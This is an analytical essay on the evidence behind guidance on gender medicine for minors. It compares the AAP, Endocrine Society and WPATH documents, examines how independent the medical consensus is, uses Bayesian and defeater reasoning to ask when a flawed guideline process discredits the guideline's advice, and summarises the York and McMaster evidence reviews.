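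| | AAP statement (2018) | Endocrine Society guideline (2017) | SOC-8 (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of document | Policy statement | Clinical practice guideline | Titled "standards of care", planned as an evidence-based guideline |
| Systematic reviews | None at first; ordered in 2023 | Two commissioned, on heart risk and bones | Several commissioned, but a narrative review of outcomes for adolescents |
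| Published grades | None | Strength and certainty | Wording shows strength; no explicit GRADE ratings |
| Age for hormones | Early adolescence onward | Usually about 16, with exceptions | No minimum |
| Main known faults | Disputed citations; reaffirmed before the review | No commissioned review of mental health outcomes; an ambiguous strong recommendation on hormones | Claimed a veto over reviewers' articles; deleted ages under outside pressure; some authors weighed words by their effect in court |

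The faults in the last row don't carry over from one body to another. WPATH's attempt to control what Johns Hopkins published is no reason to think the Endocrine Society did the same with its reviewers, and the AAP's citations have no bearing on the Society's grades. An AI that discounts all three bodies because of WPATH's emails would be holding the AAP and the Endocrine Society responsible for what WPATH did.

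But the comparison is uneven, because the public has seen far more of WPATH's private correspondence. Alabama obtained thousands of pages of it, and nobody has published a comparable collection from the AAP or the Endocrine Society. The FTC has demanded records of how the AAP developed its guidance. The AAP objects that disclosure would discourage its experts from speaking openly, which is a reasonable worry because people argue more freely in private. Still, the AAP may have fewer known faults partly because outsiders have read so little of its drafting.

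The Endocrine Society's guideline is the most informative of the three documents for the parent's question, despite its age, because it is the only one that publishes a rating of the evidence with its advice on hormones. A chatbot can therefore report the panel's doubts without having to add its own.

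## How many independent judgments stand behind the medical consensus?

Supporters of medical transition for minors often say that every major US medical association backs it. *Reaffirming Commitment to Evidence-Based Pediatric Gender Affirming Care* (2026), a statement by the physicians' advocacy group Doctors for America, calls this a "long-standing consensus among the medical community". A parent who hears this from a chatbot may well imagine about twenty panels that each studied the evidence and reached the same answer.

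The public record doesn't support the idea that each association reached its own independent judgment. Many cite the same two sources, WPATH and the Endocrine Society, and they often publicly support access to treatment rather than a particular guideline. It has also been false since February 2026 that all the associations agree, because the plastic surgeons' association no longer does.

### Who relies on whom?

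WPATH and the Endocrine Society are not fully independent of each other. According to a draft chapter in the Alabama Attorney General's *Defendants’ Summary Judgment Exhibit 182* (2024), WPATH endorsed the Society's guidelines in 2009 and 2017. An email in another exhibit from the Alabama Attorney General (2024) describes WPATH as a co-sponsor of the 2017 guideline. SOC-8's adolescent chapter then drew on that guideline for its own recommendations, as acknowledged in a draft released by the Alabama Attorney General (2024). Four of the guideline's ten authors (Stephen Rosenthal, Joshua Safer, Vin Tangpricha and Guy T'Sjoen) also co-wrote SOC-8.

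The two documents disagree about the age for hormones, so neither is simply a copy of the other. But where they agree, they count as fewer than two independent judgments.

Other associations borrow from both. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine's *Transgender and gender-diverse care* (2026), a committee opinion, cites them throughout and takes its hormone dose tables from the Endocrine Society. It advises that doctors can offer puberty blockers to young adolescents, and that hormones generally start "no sooner than age 13 or 14". For this it cites SOC-8, the Endocrine Society and a third source. But SOC-8 sets no minimum age, and the Endocrine Society's usual age is about 16, so the figure may come from the third source. A chatbot would be wrong to count this as three bodies agreeing on 13 or 14.

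The reproductive doctors reviewed more of the evidence themselves on fertility, their own specialty. They discuss studies of ovaries, eggs and pregnancies after testosterone, and acknowledge that little is known about its long-term effects on fertility. So one document can contain an independent judgment on one question and a borrowed one on another.

The American Medical Association (AMA) relies on others more openly. Its policy, reaffirmed in 2024, calls medication and surgery medically necessary "as outlined by generally-accepted standards of medical and surgical practice" (Gaffney, 2026, *Did the AMA change its position on surgery for transgender minors?*). The AMA doesn't claim to have checked those standards. When WPATH asked it to endorse SOC-8, it replied that standards of care fell "outside of our expertise".

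### Who endorsed SOC-8?

The Alabama Attorney General's *Exhibit 189* (2024) documents WPATH's search for endorsements. In June 2022 Walter Bouman, then WPATH's president, asked the AMA to "support or endorse" SOC-8. He offered to send the text under a non-disclosure agreement if the AMA agreed. The AMA declined the same day.

WPATH asked the American Psychiatric Association for only a few sentences of support. Saul Levin, the association's chief executive, replied that it supported access to evidence-based treatment, but that any statement about SOC-8 would be "in effect an endorsement" and would have to go through the association's review process. Neither association appears to have reviewed SOC-8, so neither refusal was a judgment on it.

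WPATH's members were unsure who had endorsed it. In October 2022 one member called the AAP and the Endocrine Society "our few endorsers", while others in the same email thread were still discussing how to get the AAP's endorsement.

In February 2023 SOC-8's lead author, Eli Coleman, sent colleagues a draft strategy, which the Alabama Attorney General filed in court as *Defendants’ Summary Judgment Exhibit 190* (2024). Coleman knew of endorsements from the World Association for Sexual Health and the International Society for Sexual Medicine, but had seen no public record of the latter's. Coleman wrote of the AAP, "We seemed to dodge a denouncement from them", but knew of no public support from it since. A colleague named one more endorser and asked what had become of the AAP's "promised endorsement".

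Coleman also doubted the claim, common in legal briefs, that many medical organizations had endorsed the previous edition, SOC-7. Coleman asked, "But is that true?" and suspected that they had only "referenced SOC 7" when supporting transgender health and rights. Coleman considered the claim "an extremely powerful argument" in court and wanted to find out whether it was true, partly because opponents might challenge it.

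These emails show that SOC-8's lead author could not confirm a claim that courts had heard many times. That doesn't mean the associations opposed SOC-8, or that none endorsed it later.

### How does signing a court brief differ from endorsing a guideline?

Much of the confusion comes from amicus briefs, which are arguments that outsiders to a lawsuit submit to the court. Lawyers usually draft one brief, and any number of associations can sign it. The brief addresses the legal dispute, such as whether a state may ban a treatment, and may cite a guideline. An association that endorses a guideline, by contrast, vouches for its recommendations, ideally after its own experts have reviewed them.

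An association can consistently oppose bans on treatment without endorsing a treatment guideline. One of WPATH's correspondents believed that the American Psychiatric Association had signed briefs citing WPATH's earlier standards, although it historically didn't endorse other groups' treatment guidelines. The plastic surgeons' association now recommends delaying surgery until 19, yet still opposes criminal penalties for doctors. So a list of signatures is good evidence that associations oppose bans, but weak evidence that each has considered when a 14-year-old should start hormones.

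### How much is agreement worth?

Statisticians can estimate how much information a group of overlapping opinions contains. Suppose that *n* bodies each estimate how well a treatment works, that their estimates are equally reliable, and that any two bodies' errors have a correlation of ρ. A ρ of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and a ρ of 1 means that every body makes the same error. The average of all the estimates is then only as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

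effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the judgments of twenty bodies have a correlation of 0.8, they are equivalent to 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.8) = 20 / 16.2, or about 1.2, independent judgments. Adding more bodies barely raises that number, which cannot exceed 1.25 at that correlation.

The 0.8 correlation is illustrative, and the true value is unknown. At 0.3 the twenty bodies would count as about three independent judgments, and at 0.1 as about seven. A low count means that the other nineteen bodies add little reassurance to the first. It doesn't mean that they are wrong, since one good panel can be right and the others can be right to follow it.

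But associations have their own experts, who may examine a guideline properly before endorsing it. Their approval is stronger evidence than a signature alone if they are willing to object, as the AAP's reviewers were in 2022. The AAP's objections to SOC-8 that year came from members of its sections on endocrinology and on LGBT health, who had reviewed three chapters, according to its letter in an exhibit from the Alabama Attorney General.

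Real scrutiny lowers the correlation, but probably not to zero. The AAP's section on LGBT health had also signed the academy's 2018 statement, so it was partly comparing SOC-8 with its own position. Even separate panels have to read the same few small studies, and if those studies are misleading, the panels will tend to make the same mistake. This applies equally to panels that conclude against treatment.

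### What changed in 2026?

The American Society of Plastic Surgeons broke with the other associations on February 3. Its *Position Statement on Gender Surgery for Children and Adolescents* (2026) finds "insufficient evidence demonstrating a favorable risk-benefit ratio" for the whole pathway of hormonal and surgical treatment in minors. It recommends that surgeons delay chest, genital and facial surgery until the patient is "at least 19 years old". The statement gives no guidance on whether to use puberty blockers or hormones, as Axios' *Plastic surgeons urge against surgeries for trans youths* (2026) points out.

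Before this change, the society had already told its members in August 2024 that it had endorsed no other body's recommendations for adolescents and that the evidence was of low certainty.

The new statement is not a fully independent judgment either. The society describes it as "not a clinical practice guideline". Instead of doing a systematic review, the society relied on published ones, including Britain's Cass Review and the US health department's 2025 report. It refers members to an appendix of the US report for a summary of the evidence. According to the advocacy site Transgender Map, the board did not consult the society's task force on gender surgery, whose members protested in an open letter.

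The statement also came soon after a January meeting of medical societies hosted by Mehmet Oz, who runs the federal agency for Medicare and Medicaid. The Washington Examiner's *AMA flip-flops on gender surgeries for minors* reports that the plastic surgeons were the only association there to reject surgery before age 19. An AI that discounts WPATH for listening to Levine should also consider whether the plastic surgeons gave in to pressure, though this evidence doesn't prove that they did.

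The AMA's position is harder to determine because reporters received two versions of it. The Daily Signal's *Is the American Medical Association Really Changing Course on Transgender Surgery* quotes a version in which the AMA called the evidence on surgery for minors "insufficient for us to make a definitive statement" and said it "agrees with ASPS that surgical interventions in minors should be generally deferred to adulthood". The version in Becker's *AMA clarifies position on gender-affirming surgeries for minors* also advises deferring surgery, but it omits the agreement with ASPS and adds that the physician, patient and family should decide.

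*Doctors’ group endorses restrictions on gender-related surgery for minors* (Jacobs, 2026), in the *New York Times*, reported that two major medical groups had backed limits on surgery for the first time. In March the American Medical Association told members in a newsletter that its board had agreed on wording for reporters but was "not changing AMA policy". According to the Washington Examiner, the AMA also denied in the newsletter that the wording about agreeing with the plastic surgeons "came from the AMA". That denial is hard to reconcile with The Daily Signal's report that the AMA had given the outlet the statement. The *Times* defended its story, according to The Advocate.

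A chatbot can accurately report that the AMA's formal policy still supports medical transition, and that the AMA told reporters in February that surgery should generally wait until adulthood. In that statement, the AMA did not recommend the same delay for puberty blockers or hormones.

The AAP kept its position. Its president, Andrew Racine, said its guidance "does not include a blanket recommendation for surgery for minors" and that patients, families and physicians, "not politicians", should decide, Gaffney reports.

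The American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry (2026), which has 11,000 members, also continued its support. In a letter to the health secretary on February 17, it opposed a plan to end Medicaid funding for these treatments and repeated its policy that young people should have access to "multidisciplinary, evidence-based, trauma-informed gender-affirming health care".

The letter contains some independent work. It doesn't cite WPATH or the Endocrine Society, and it criticizes the health department's review in detail. Its objections include that the review had no published protocol and treated uncertain benefits as absent. But criticizing a review is easier than conducting one. The letter's main evidence of benefit is a study of 432 patients that found less suicidality after hormone treatment than before it. That comparison can't separate the effect of the hormones from the effects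 of time or other care.

### The exchange in the *New England Journal of Medicine*

In late November the journal published two opposing opinion articles about the health department's review. In one, Daphna Stroumsa and Kellan Baker called the review "driven by political rather than scientific considerations". *NEJM, the 'World's Most Prestigious Medical Journal,' Endorses the Existence* (Vaca, 2026), which quotes them, criticizes the journal for publishing the other side. Stroumsa and Baker described a patient who took puberty blockers at 12 and testosterone at 15, and called this the standard of care. Under the Endocrine Society's guideline, testosterone at 15 would be an exception.

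The psychiatrist Kathleen McDeavitt argued that there had been no randomized trials and that the observational studies were "methodologically fragile". According to Angelus News' *New England Journal of Medicine publishes article against gender interventions for minors*, she also wrote that most US medical organizations had refused to acknowledge the lack of evidence. That criticism is unfair to the Endocrine Society, whose panel published low grades for the evidence in 2017.

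Neither article reported a new study, and McDeavitt was defending a review she had helped write, so the exchange doesn't add two more independent reviews of the evidence. It does show that the journal's editors thought the question was worth debating in public, which is a reason for a chatbot to mention the disagreement.

### How one sentence becomes dozens of sources

News stories can make a consensus look larger than it is. In March 2024 the journalist Jesse Singal noticed that a CNN article described gender-affirming care as "medically necessary, evidence-based care that uses a multidisciplinary approach". Singal's *Why Is The Same Misleading Language About Youth Gender Medicine Copied* lists about three dozen CNN articles by many different reporters, going back to May 2022, that contain the same sentence or a close variant. Only three attributed the view to anyone, citing "LGBTQ advocates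 and many physicians".

Singal thought the sentence read like an activist press release but found no such release, so its origin is unknown. CNN told him that news outlets normally give reporters guidance on accurate language, which suggests the copying may have happened inside the newsroom.

Training data drawn from news sites would include the sentence under dozens of headlines and bylines. Developers try to remove duplicate pages, but one sentence repeated in otherwise different articles can easily survive. Since models tend to favor repeated claims, a single editorial decision could affect their answers as though many reporters had each checked the evidence. Singal didn't test any models, so this effect is plausible but undemonstrated.

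Claims against medical transition can spread in the same way. *Fact Check*, from Erin in the Morning, a newsletter that supports these treatments, objects that Singal linked to an article by SEGM, not to a French medical authority, when he wrote that France was "pulling back". It adds that France's society of pediatric endocrinologists recommends treatment. A chatbot could avoid both mistakes by checking what the named body published.

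## Does a flawed process discredit a guideline's conclusions?

Many associations rely on WPATH, so faults in how it wrote SOC-8 could matter well beyond WPATH. Even a corrupt process would not prove the advice wrong, but the process is still relevant, along with the evidence, to judging that advice.

### Was the process corrupt, so the advice is wrong?

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim by its origin instead of its content. *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement, 2002) gives the example of a politician who backs a position on gun control only because a study shows voters would otherwise reject her. Her motive is poor, but her position may still be right. Taking it even though it hurt her campaign would have shown courage, but it wouldn't have made the position right.

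Klement also explains when a belief's origin is evidence of its truth. If someone with good eyesight sees a cat on a mat in daylight, the way they formed the belief is a strong reason to accept it. A bad process usually isn't a comparable reason to reject a belief. Someone who puts yes-or-no questions to a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers, will be right about half the time, so learning that a belief came from the toy leaves it without support but doesn't show that it is false. The origin would count against the belief's truth only if the process were "anti-reliable", producing false beliefs much more often than true ones, and Klement thinks such processes are rare.

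WPATH deleted its minimum ages to keep the AAP from opposing SOC-8, which is a poor reason to change medical advice. But there is no reason to think giving in to the AAP usually makes medical advice worse. The AAP had objected partly because the ages for surgery lacked evidence, so giving in could have improved the guideline.

Kaliebe, one of Alabama's expert witnesses, concluded from WPATH's internal documents that SOC-8 "cannot be trusted to establish quality care" for young people. Taken literally, this avoids the genetic fallacy, because it leaves open whether SOC-8's advice is correct. Readers commit the fallacy if they go on to infer that the advice is harmful, which is easy to do without noticing. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) has since sent federal officials an account of how WPATH wrote SOC-8, to consider before they finalize rules on Medicare and Medicaid. That account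 may be a good reason not to rely on SOC-8, but the officials would need other evidence to conclude that the treatments do more harm than good.

### Does only the evidence matter?

This answer works for a reader who examines the evidence. *Genetic Fallacy*, a page on the logic website Fallacy Files, distinguishes arguments from testimony. A liar can give a sound argument, which anyone can check, but a liar's testimony deserves little credit because the listener has only the liar's word. The legal scholar Charles Barzun similarly argues that in law, a rule's origins are relevant when a lawyer is relying on authority.

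A parent who is told only that "WPATH recommends it" is relying on WPATH's word. If that word turns out to be unreliable, the parent loses their only reason to believe the advice, even if good evidence exists that they haven't seen. So a chatbot that dismisses WPATH's faults because "only the evidence matters" has to present the evidence instead of repeating WPATH's conclusion.

Readers can check some of a guideline's claims themselves but must take others on trust. Anyone can look up the studies SOC-8 cites, but even a reader who checks them all is trusting the authors not to have left out others, and the adolescent chapter's narrative review had no fixed method for choosing studies. Judging the treatment by the evidence alone therefore requires a literature search that doesn't depend on WPATH.

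### Undercutting and rebutting defeaters

The philosopher John Pollock developed terms to describe how someone can lose a reason to believe a claim without learning that the claim is false. Most everyday reasoning is "defeasible", meaning that it gives good grounds for a conclusion that new information can still overturn. Pollock calls such information a "defeater".

In *Defeasible Reasoning*, Pollock imagines someone who has seen many swans, all white, and concludes that every swan is white. Seeing a black swan would be a rebutting defeater, meaning a reason to think the conclusion is false. Hearing from Herbert, an ornithologist, that some swans aren't white would be one too. Then Simon, who is very reliable, warns that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's warning is an undercutting defeater because it removes the reason for believing Herbert. It isn't evidence that all swans are white, since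 Herbert "might have accidentally gotten it right".

Most of the WPATH emails are undercutting defeaters, like Simon's warning. A rebutting defeater would be something like a well-run trial in which adolescents did worse on hormones than without them. Even the plastic surgeons' 2026 statement is mostly undercutting. It found "insufficient evidence" of a favorable balance between benefits and risks, which is different from showing that the treatments aren't worthwhile.

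Philosophers still argue about whether Pollock's account fits beliefs formed directly, such as perceptual beliefs. *Undercutting Defeat* defends roughly his account for beliefs inferred from other beliefs. Someone who trusts a treatment because a guideline recommends it is making that kind of inference.

*Defeaters in Epistemology*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that a defeater can also be partial, leaving a belief with less support than before but still some. A defeater can itself be defeated. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, an observer sees blue widgets on an assembly line and then learns that a blue light is shining on them. The observer looks at one in normal light and finds that it is blue, so the light on the assembly line no longer matters. WPATH's advice could regain support in the same way if people with no connection to WPATH reviewed the studies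 and reached the same conclusion, even though the emails would still be embarrassing.

Some allegations about how a guideline was made are misleading, so an AI should check an allegation before discounting a guideline because of it. For example, Cantor's claim that WPATH removed the minimum ages after publication doesn't match the exhibits.

Pollock adds that a conclusion still stands if at least one argument for it survives. This matters for SOC-8 because WPATH didn't develop all of its advice from scratch. In the planning emails published as Robinson (2024), Karen Robinson of Johns Hopkins told the chapter leaders that they could consider adopting other organizations' recommendations after a limited search for newer studies. Vin Tangpricha, the head of the hormone chapter, reported in July 2018 that the group had "edited and reaffirmed" some of the Endocrine Society's recommendations. Any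 of these that reached the final text keep whatever support the Society's panel gave them, even if WPATH's endorsement adds none.

### How much trust does a recommendation lose?

Hahn, Harris and Corner argue in *Argument Content and Argument Source* that traditional theories of argument offer little on how a source's reliability affects an argument's strength. They favor a Bayesian approach, which here means comparing how likely the recommendation would be if the treatment were worthwhile with how likely it would be if it weren't.

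All the numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose a reader starts with a probability of 0.5 that a treatment's benefits exceed its harms. A sound panel would recommend the treatment with probability 0.9 if they do and 0.3 if they don't, since even careful panels make mistakes. After the panel recommends it, Bayes' rule gives:

probability = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

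If the panel is instead so committed to the treatment that it would recommend it with probability 0.9 either way, its recommendation carries no information, and the reader's probability stays at 0.5. The table also includes a reader who thinks the panel is equally likely to be sound or committed, and one who faces an anti-reliable panel of the kind Klement describes.

| Kind of panel | Chance it recommends if benefits exceed harms | Chance it recommends if they don't | Reader's probability after the recommendation |
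|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Committed in advance | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| Equally likely to be sound or committed | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Anti-reliable | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.25 |

The uncertain reader ends up at 0.60, slightly below the midpoint between 0.75 and 0.50, because a committed panel recommends treatments more often, so the recommendation is itself slight evidence that the panel was committed.

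When a reader who trusted the panel learns of its commitment, their confidence in the treatment falls from 0.75 to 0.5. This only returns them to where they started, though it can feel like bad news about the treatment. Someone who had already read the studies and settled on 0.7 or 0.2 would return to that number instead. The starting point has to come from the evidence, because the calculation can't supply it.

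Discovering that a panel was biased also matters less when the evidence was thin. With only a few small studies, even an honest panel can't tell good treatments from bad ones very well. If it would recommend a worthwhile treatment with probability 0.8 and a harmful one with probability 0.6, its recommendation raises a reader's confidence that the treatment is worthwhile only from 0.5 to about 0.57. Learning that such a panel was biased should therefore lower that confidence only slightly.

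The Bayesian account also explains why arguments from origin sometimes seem reasonable. *Because Hitler did it! quantitative tests of Bayesian argumentation using ad hominem* (Harris, Hsu and Madsen, 2012) applied it to the argument that an idea is bad because Hitler favored it. In three experiments, people's judgments of the argument responded to the probabilities that the account treats as relevant. A bad source counts against an idea only to the extent that the source favors bad ideas more often than good ones.

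### When does a fault count against the treatment?

A flaw in the process can be evidence against the treatment itself when it hides unfavorable results. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman who shows a customer a chart in which one model has a lower projected lifetime cost. The chart may be accurate, but the salesman chose it, so a careful customer will wonder about the charts he didn't show.

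Economists have worked out how suspicious that customer should be. Suppose sellers know their quality on a scale from 1 to 5 and can either prove it at no cost or say nothing. If buyers assume that silent sellers are average, a seller with a 5 does better by proving it. Buyers can then infer that a silent seller has a 4 at best, so sellers with a 4 prove it too, and so on until only those with a 1 have nothing to gain. Buyers should therefore assume that a silent seller has a 1.

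Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but couldn't lie. The other guessed the number. The first player earned more for higher guesses, and the second for more accurate ones. Players with the highest numbers almost always revealed them, but some with middling numbers kept quiet. They earned more by doing so because the guessers overestimated hidden numbers.

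The guessers did better when they got immediate feedback after each round. Readers of medical guidelines rarely get such feedback, so they probably react too little when a review is missing.

The same reasoning applies to a sponsor of medical reviews. Start again at 0.5, leaving the guideline's recommendation aside. Suppose the sponsor withholds a review with probability 0.5 if the treatment's harms exceed its benefits, because the review is then likelier to be unfavorable, and with probability 0.2 if the benefits exceed the harms. When the reader learns that the sponsor has withheld a review, the probability that the treatment is worthwhile becomes:

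(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.10 / 0.35 ≈ 0.29

This is well below the starting point, so the withholding is a rebutting defeater. It gives the reader a reason to think that the treatment does more harm than good, even though they haven't seen any results.

### Other reasons for silence

One objection is that sponsors withhold reviews for reasons unrelated to the results. Duke University's *Disclosure models* (2025), a set of lecture slides, warns against assuming the worst when disclosure is costly or when the silent party may have nothing to disclose. The CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018), from Columbia Law School, describes one study in which top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings, and another in which the highest-rated restaurants didn't disclose their hygiene ratings. Jin and colleagues also mention fear of lawsuits, and some SOC-8 authors were certainly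 thinking about litigation.

WPATH had a motive of this kind. In the emails published as Robinson and Kelly (2024), Donna Kelly of WPATH sent Robinson her notes from a December 2017 board discussion. The board saw the standards as WPATH's own "internal work product" and asked why, if it was paying for the review, "why wouldn't we own the results?" An organization that thinks it owns the results might withhold favorable results as well as unfavorable ones. If it is equally likely to withhold results whether the treatment is harmful or worthwhile, the reader's probability that the treatment is worthwhile stays at 0.5. If the chance of withholding is 0.4 for a harmful treatment and 0.3 for a worthwhile one, that probability falls only to about 0.43.

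But WPATH's 2020 policy also required authors to intend to advance transgender health "in a positive manner", an intention that is easier to show with a favorable review. So the probabilities were probably unequal, though nobody can say by how much.

How much WPATH kept from readers also matters. The Hopkins team published its hormone review in 2021, so the opinion website UnHerd was too sweeping when it wrote that WPATH "blocked researchers from publishing their findings". Even Miceli, a critic of medical transition for minors, cites that review in testimony to the US Senate.

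The material WPATH tried to control was also easier to replace than a hidden drug trial. Robinson reminded Kelly that the "data" in question were "our review of existing publications". If a sponsor hides a review of published studies, another team can find the same studies and review them again, whereas outsiders may never learn the results of a trial that a company hides. The figure of 0.29 is a guess about what a missing review contained, and an actual review of the same studies should replace it.

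Rivalry makes such a review more likely. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) studied when competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that competition generally isn't enough if the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, but that it can help if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. WPATH's supporters and critics are strongly opposed, so each side has good reason to publish what the other leaves out.

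The same suspicion applies to the critics. Emails that showed careful work at WPATH would have been less useful to Alabama in court, so they are probably underrepresented among those made public.

### How far does a fault reach?

Some faults affect only one recommendation. SOC-8 reopened a statement in its adult assessment chapter after it had passed the vote. That is a reason to re-examine the statement, but it has almost no bearing on SOC-8's advice about voice therapy.

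The adolescent chapter's use of a narrative review has a broader effect. It weakens the chapter's whole account of how young patients fare, including the passages nobody has criticized, but it does not affect the advice on hormones for adults.

WPATH's claim to a veto over the Hopkins articles has the widest implications because it came from the organization's leaders. It is a reason to trust WPATH somewhat less on everything, including future editions, though the loss of trust needn't be the same for every chapter. For a chapter that courts and legislators ignored, a reader might put the chance of a sound process at 0.9. In the earlier example, that would give a recommendation a probability of about 0.71, compared with 0.75 for a panel the reader fully trusts. For advice on treating minors, which WPATH's authors knew they might have to defend in court, a 0.5 chance of a sound process might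 be more reasonable, which would lower the recommendation's probability to 0.60.

A flawed process can even make some statements more believable. A panel committed to its advice has a strong incentive to present it as well supported, so the panel is unlikely to exaggerate the weaknesses it admits. A chatbot can therefore rely on the doubt stated in SOC-8 about departing from the Dutch approach, even if it discounts much of the surrounding chapter.

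### What would a sound process have said about the ages?

Asking what the panel would have written without a fault is the best way to find out what the fault changed. The answer differs for WPATH's two changes to the minimum ages.

After Levine asked WPATH to remove the ages, it first changed them from recommendations to suggestions. A sound panel would have written "suggest" from the beginning, because the ages were based on expert opinion. So the episode is a reason to trust WPATH less, but not to reject the new wording.

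The deletion is harder to assess. Under the 2018 plan, every statement that won enough votes would go into SOC-8. The minimum ages had won enough votes, so a panel that followed its rules would have published them as suggestions, including 14 for hormones.

But a sound process would have differed from the actual one long before the vote. The panel would have had a systematic review of treatment for adolescents, though probably one with few studies. It could then have suggested a minimum age of 16 for hormones, as in the Dutch studies, suggested 14 and admitted that this was a judgment, or set no age and explained why. Even deleting the ages in response to the AAP's objection could have been proper if WPATH had put the change to another vote and published its reasons.

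The question of what a sound panel would have concluded has a range of plausible answers, and people can choose the one that suits them. A supporter of WPATH will imagine a panel that sets the minimum age at 14, and a critic will imagine one that sets it at 18. It helps to start from what the panel had approved before the fault occurred, and to look at what other teams concluded from the same studies.

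The lack of a minimum age in WPATH's final guideline is not an argument for starting hormones at 14, whatever a sound panel would have chosen. A chatbot also shouldn't present 14, the age in the draft, as WPATH's "real" advice, because the draft had little evidence behind it either.

### What about values?

WPATH's defenders can reply that a recommendation combines a prediction about what a treatment will do with a view about what matters, and that evidence alone can't settle that view.

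The phrase "benefits exceed harms" in the Bayesian example obscures this problem. Two doctors could agree on exactly how much hormones relieve distress and how often they impair fertility, and still disagree about whether the trade is worth making. Robinson recognized this in her 2018 template for SOC-8's chapters, where she asked authors to describe the role of values in each recommendation. In her notes, she also gave examples of statements that need no systematic review. One, which no study could prove or disprove, was that health services should be available to sex workers on the principles of nondiscrimination and the right to health.

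This reply is correct but incomplete. Caring a great deal about access to treatment didn't make authors corrupt, and panels using GRADE are supposed to take values into account. A panel that includes transgender people may also understand what patients hope for better than a team of statisticians would.

But values make an open process more important. Readers can check a panel's account of the evidence against the studies, but they can't judge its values unless the panel states them. The Endocrine Society's panel stated the values behind its recommendation on puberty blockers. WPATH's leaders deleted the minimum ages from their guideline to satisfy the AAP. That wasn't a judgment about what matters to patients, so the appeal to values does little to defend it.

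A panel's values can't substitute for missing evidence either. A panel that cares most about relieving distress still has to find out whether hormones relieve it. The parent of the 14-year-old may also weigh fertility differently than the panel did, so a chatbot should present the panel's priorities as value judgments and let the family apply its own.

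## What do evidence reviews made outside WPATH find?

Faults in how WPATH worked can't show whether its advice is right, so someone outside WPATH has to review the studies. Several teams have, and nearly all found that puberty blockers and hormones change the body as doctors intend, but that the evidence on whether adolescents feel better afterwards is weak. Health authorities that have read this evidence still give opposite advice.

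### The reviews

A University of York team conducted the most influential set of evidence reviews. England's National Health Service (NHS) funded the team to review the research for the pediatrician Hilary Cass, whom it had asked to examine its services for young people with gender dysphoria. The NHS had no part in conducting the reviews or drawing their conclusions. *Interventions to suppress puberty in adolescents experiencing gender dysphoria or incongruence* (Taylor, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) covers puberty blockers, and the team's *Masculinising and feminising hormone interventions for adolescents experiencing gender dysphoria or incongruence* (2024) covers hormones.

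SEGM, the group critical of WPATH's approach, commissioned a later set of reviews from McMaster University in Canada. Gordon Guyatt, who helped develop GRADE, is one of the authors. The set includes *Puberty blockers for gender dysphoria in youth* (Miroshnychenko, Roldan and colleagues, 2025), *Gender affirming hormone therapy for individuals with gender dysphoria aged <26 years* (Miroshnychenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), and *Mastectomy for Individuals with Gender Dysphoria Younger Than 26 Years*.

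| Review | Studies | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| York, blockers | 50 (11 cohort, 8 cross-sectional, 31 before-and-after) | 1 high quality, 25 moderate, 24 low |
| York, hormones | 53 (12 cohort, 9 cross-sectional, 32 before-and-after) | 1 high quality, 33 moderate, 19 low |
| McMaster, blockers | 10 (3 with a comparison group, 7 before-and-after) | Very low certainty for every effect |
| McMaster, hormones | 24 (9 with a comparison group, 13 before-and-after, 2 case series) | Mostly very low certainty, with one low rating for depression |
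| McMaster, breast removal | Mostly case series (34) | High certainty for some complications, low or very low for benefits |

The cohort studies York reviewed followed two groups over time, and the cross-sectional studies compared groups at one point in time. Before-and-after studies and case series have no untreated group.

York scored how well researchers ran each study, while McMaster used GRADE to rate how confident a reader can be that the treatment caused the effect. A chatbot that treats York's "moderate-quality evidence" as GRADE's "moderate certainty" would overstate the certainty of the evidence.

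Sweden's and Finland's reviews came from government bodies. *Sex, Gender and Gender Identity* reports that Sweden's health technology agency found insufficient evidence for the presumed benefits of treatment, and documented risks. The Finnish reviewers didn't grade the quality of individual studies because they considered all of them poorly designed.

Utah's review was the most favorable. State legislators ordered it in 2023, when they restricted treatment for minors. A University of Utah pharmacy team wrote the review, which is more than 1,000 pages long, and the state published it in May 2025. The team concluded that the evidence supports blockers and hormones as effective and safe. Many of the studies that the York and McMaster teams reviewed also reported improvement, especially with hormones, but both teams doubted that the studies could show what caused it.

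All these teams reviewed many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. HHS (2026), the US health department's overview, adds even less because it summarizes other teams' reviews.

### Puberty blockers

Blockers reliably stop puberty, but their effect on distress is much less clear. Taylor and colleagues found only two studies of adequate quality that measured gender dysphoria before and after treatment, one of 44 British patients and one of 70 Dutch patients. Neither found a change. This could mean that blockers didn't help, or that they kept dysphoria from getting worse as puberty went on.

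Only one study in the York review tried to compare blockers with psychological support alone. Both groups functioned better after six months of support. The patients who then started blockers improved further over the following year, while the others only maintained their earlier gains. This is the most encouraging result for blockers, but the sample was small and the researchers reported little about the support. Because patients began improving before they started blockers, a clinic without a comparison group could easily credit the drugs with that earlier improvement.

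Miroshnychenko and colleagues pooled two studies with comparison groups, covering 103 patients. After a year, patients on puberty blockers had gained 7.67 points more than the comparison groups on a 100-point scale of everyday functioning. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2 points worse to 17.34 points better, so the data are compatible with a large benefit or a slight harm. The team found no data on deaths by suicide.

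The evidence of physical harm is more consistent. In five studies with 222 patients, bone density in the lower spine fell by 0.72 standard deviations relative to others of the same age. York's reviewers thought the pattern was clear enough that doctors should warn patients about it, although McMaster's team rated the certainty as very low here too. Neither team could conclude much about the effects on fertility or the developing brain.

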